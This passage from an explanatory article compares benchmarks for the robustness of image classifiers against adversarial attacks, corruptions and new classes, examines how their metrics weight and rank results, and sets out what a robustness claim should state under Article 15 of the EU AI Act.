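In a separate experiment with networks trained on LPIPS attacks, longer training raised the average CR but lowered the worst CR, because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks. Adding a million generated training images raised the average CR to 69.14 but had little effect on the worst CR. Dai and colleagues call that average a record, but they measured it with weaker attacks and warn that these scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard.

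The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, is meant to show whether accuracy collapses when an attack differs slightly from those used in training:

SC = largest value of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| ÷ |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|,

where P₁ is an attack used in training, P₂ is any attack in the test, and s is the specialist's error rate. The formula covers only pairs of attacks whose s values differ by no more than three percentage points. A lower constant is better.

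The constant is very sensitive to small differences between specialists' error rates. The leader by worst CR has an SC of 4,947. The formula would give that value if the leader's accuracy differed by 49.47 points between two attacks whose specialist error rates were 0.01 points apart. Retraining the specialists could easily change such a small gap, and a gap of 0.1 points would reduce the value for that pair to 495. The MultiRobustBench website advises using the constant only to compare defences trained against the same attacks.

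### Progress since 2023

RobustBench's records show that networks have become more robust to attacks bounded by a single norm. Progress against many attacks is less clear, partly because the MultiRobustBench leaderboard still used only CIFAR-10 and the same nine attacks in December 2025. Talluri names the amount of testing required as one obstacle to better worst-case results, because the number of tests per model grows with the number of attacks times the number of attack strengths.

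Training against several kinds of attack also requires choosing how much weight to give each. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains CIFAR-10 networks on norm-based attacks and 18 "semantic" ones, which transform the image in ways that pixel norms describe poorly. Giving the norm-based attacks more weight made the networks more robust to them and shifted the balance away from the semantic ones, while overall accuracy under attack stayed about the same. Overall accuracy can therefore stay stable even when different attacks succeed. The paper leaves rigorous benchmarks for these trade-offs to future work.

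Hou and Liu also describe limited gains from training on several threats, new loss functions, larger networks and ensembles (groups of networks that decide together). They cite evidence that larger networks are more robust across attack strengths, while Dai and colleagues found that smaller ResNets usually did better across attack types. These findings are compatible because a large network may learn to resist many strengths of the attack it trained on without learning to resist other types.

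### One measure for known and unknown images

*A comprehensive assessment benchmark for rigorously evaluating deep learning image classifiers* (Spratling, 2025) also includes images that the classifier should reject. Its five kinds of image are clean, corrupted (for example by noise, blur or artificial weather), attacked, from new classes, and unrecognisable, such as random blobs or scrambled pixels. The classifier rejects an image if its top softmax score for that image is below a threshold. The tester uses the same threshold for all five kinds and sets it so that 95% of correctly classified clean images pass.

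The measure is the detection accuracy rate (DAR):

DAR = (accepted images with the right label + rejected images whose top label was wrong) ÷ all images.

Any label is wrong for an image from a new class, so only rejection counts as correct. Suppose the top label is right for 940 of 1,000 clean images, and the program accepts 893 of these and rejects 47. If it also rejects 30 of the 60 wrongly labelled images, the DAR is (893 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 92.3%.

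The table gives Spratling's results for CIFAR-10. The first four rows are ResNet-18 networks, and MeanSparse is the much larger RobustBench record holder. PixMix mixes extra patterns into the training images.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | New classes | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.20% | 80.92% | 3.57% | 74.61% | 62.62% | 62.98% |
| Added noise | 89.24% | 84.94% | 29.60% | 51.93% | 56.28% | 62.40% |
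| Adversarial training | 85.50% | 80.26% | 68.55% | 49.76% | 13.31% | 59.48% |
| PixMix | 92.91% | 85.36% | 5.59% | 87.98% | 99.73% | 74.31% |
| MeanSparse | 92.06% | 86.71% | 86.43% | 60.10% | 22.42% | 69.54% |

The PixMix network has the best average, but it handled only 5.59% of attacked images correctly. The network trained with added noise has the best minimum, 29.60%, but one of the lowest averages. This is the same reversal as with cameras A and B, but with measured results.

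Spratling concludes that much of the effort to improve adversarial robustness may have been wasted, because an attacker can fool the resulting networks with random patterns. This conclusion depends heavily on how the results are averaged, because unrecognisable images get the same weight as clean ones. Without the unrecognisable images, MeanSparse would average 81.3% and PixMix 68.0%, reversing their order. Unrecognisable images may deserve that weight for a website where anyone can upload any picture, but a camera that reads signs will rarely encounter them.

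Adversarial training doesn't always cause this weakness either. On ImageNet, two adversarially trained networks correctly handled 96% and 99% of the unrecognisable images, but only about 46% of the images from new classes. The result on new classes would matter more for a camera that has never learned R-118.

A network also gets DAR credit for rejecting an attacked image when its top label is wrong. A network trained with another method, RegMixup, had 0% accuracy under both of the benchmark's attacks but a DAR of 14.77% on the same kind of image, so all of that credit came from rejections. The benchmark uses AutoAttack, which tries to change the label but doesn't try to push the wrong label's score above the threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could try to do both, so the "attacked" column may be too optimistic.

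Spratling also tried a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images and reported similar rankings. PixMix stayed first among the five ResNet-18 training methods on CIFAR-10, but ordinary training fell from third to last.

### Adding accuracies or counting wins

Spratling averages percentages, but a benchmark can also rank classifiers by how many others each one beats. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does both. It covers 23 types of image change: 12 attacks (AutoAttack's four methods under each of three norms) and 11 common corruptions, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression.

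The study trained 40 pre-trained networks further on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite photographs. It used two adversarial training methods and three schedules for each network and dataset, which produced 1,440 classifiers. Each classifier's accuracy was measured on clean images, under each of the three norms and under the common corruptions, giving 7,200 results.

For each schedule, there are 80 designs to rank. The sum score adds a design's accuracies over the six datasets and five conditions, so a perfect design would score 30. The Borda score comes from a voting method. Each of the 30 pairs of dataset and condition ranks the designs, and a design gets points for every rank it stands above the bottom:

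B(i) = sum over pairs v of [m_v − rank_v(i)],

where m_v is the lowest rank in pair v. With no ties, a design that beats 70 of the other 79 in one pair gets 70 points from it.

A large ConvNeXt (a convolutional network), pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images and then trained with TRADES, ranked first by both Borda score and sum score. Its sum score of 19.79 corresponds to an average accuracy of 66%. But the designs ranked second and third by Borda score had sum scores of 18.74 and 18.87, so adding accuracies reverses their order. The design ranked fourth by Borda score was in the top two by sum score.

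The Borda score removes differences in scale between easy and hard conditions, but it also discards the size of each advantage. Beating the next design by 0.1 points earns as much as beating it by 20. Adding or removing a design can also change which of two others ranks higher, even though neither of them has changed. The score is therefore useful for choosing among the designs in a study but unsuitable for certifying a single camera.

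The study's third measure is the average strength of the rank correlation between conditions. It was about 0.80, so designs that did well under one condition usually did well under the others. However, the measure ignores the sign of each correlation. If the best designs against L∞ attacks were always the worst against snow, that would count as perfect consistency.

Two of the study's five test conditions weren't really new, although it describes all five as unseen during training. The networks had trained on L∞ attacks with the same budget of 4/255, and clean images aren't a disturbance. The results are better evidence about the L1, L2 and corruption tests.

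### What these benchmarks leave out

None of the three benchmarks covers all four threats.

| Benchmark | Adversarial attack | Bit flips | New classes | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRobustBench | Nine types | No | No | No |
| Spratling | L∞ and L2 | No | Rejection only | Artificial virtual drift only |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | L1, L2 and L∞ | No | No | Artificial virtual drift only |

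The corruptions count as virtual drift only in a loose sense, because they are sets of altered images that don't change over time. None of the benchmarks changes the correct labels, measures recovery or tests threats from different columns together.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) proposes 23 metrics but covers only two kinds of threat, attacks on the image and common corruptions. Two of the metrics would be useful for any threat: the share of images that a defence newly gets right and the share it newly gets wrong. A defence that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% may have corrected 6% of the images and spoiled 5%, and the spoiled images could all belong to one safety-critical class, such as stop signs.

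### What a claim of robustness should state

A buyer can apply different weights only if the seller publishes each result separately and explains how the tester obtained it. The table lists what a claim should include, with an invented example for a sign camera.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threats tested and not tested | Attacks, accidental bit flips and one new class, but no changed codes |
| Strengths | L∞ budget of 4/255; bit error rate of 0.01% in 8-bit weights; 500 labelled images of the new class |
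| Attacker's knowledge | All weights and the rejection threshold, but not which bits have flipped |
| Combinations | Attack and bit flips simultaneously; new class separately |
| Number of trials | 3,000 fault patterns, 1,000 images and five training runs |
| Spread | Mean, standard deviation, worst result and share of fault patterns with accuracy below 80% |
| Permitted retraining | None after attacks or faults; up to 100 batches of 128 images for the new class |

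The seller's claim should report accuracy on clean images, under each threat, and under each tested combination of threats. It should count rejected images separately from wrongly labelled ones. A summary score can follow, along with its weights. If the seller uses the integral resilience indicator, which combines loss and recovery, the claim should also state the length of the observation period.

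The claim should count fault patterns, images and training runs separately, because each covers a different source of chance.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law requires much less detail. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Cars have their own EU approval rules, so the article doesn't automatically apply to a sign camera, but it is a useful comparison.

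According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider's instructions for use must declare the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't specify an attack strength, bit error rate, number of trials or minimum accuracy.

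Its coverage of the four threats is uneven:

- **Adversarial attacks** appear by name. Technical solutions must address them "where appropriate", along with the poisoning of training data.
- **Bit flips** don't appear by name. Accidental ones fit the requirement to be as resilient as possible to faults within the system. A Rowhammer attack fits the requirement to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities.
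- **New classes and drift** don't appear by name either, though the requirement for consistent performance over the lifecycle could cover both. For systems that keep learning, the article deals specifically with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The article mentions faults in the system and in its environment but doesn't require threats to be tested together. It also doesn't state how much retraining a system may need before its performance no longer counts as consistent.

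The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these three terms. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in the provisions and aim to inform harmonised standards, which turn such general duties into detailed technical requirements. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

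Providers have more time to prepare. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for AI in regulated products moved by 12 months, which puts them in August 2028. The passages on benchmarks and declared accuracy in the August 2026 copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu match the Commission's earlier text.

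Compliance guidance can be just as general. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The makers of cameras A and B could both answer yes, although one camera mislabels 80% of signs under attack and the other 40%.
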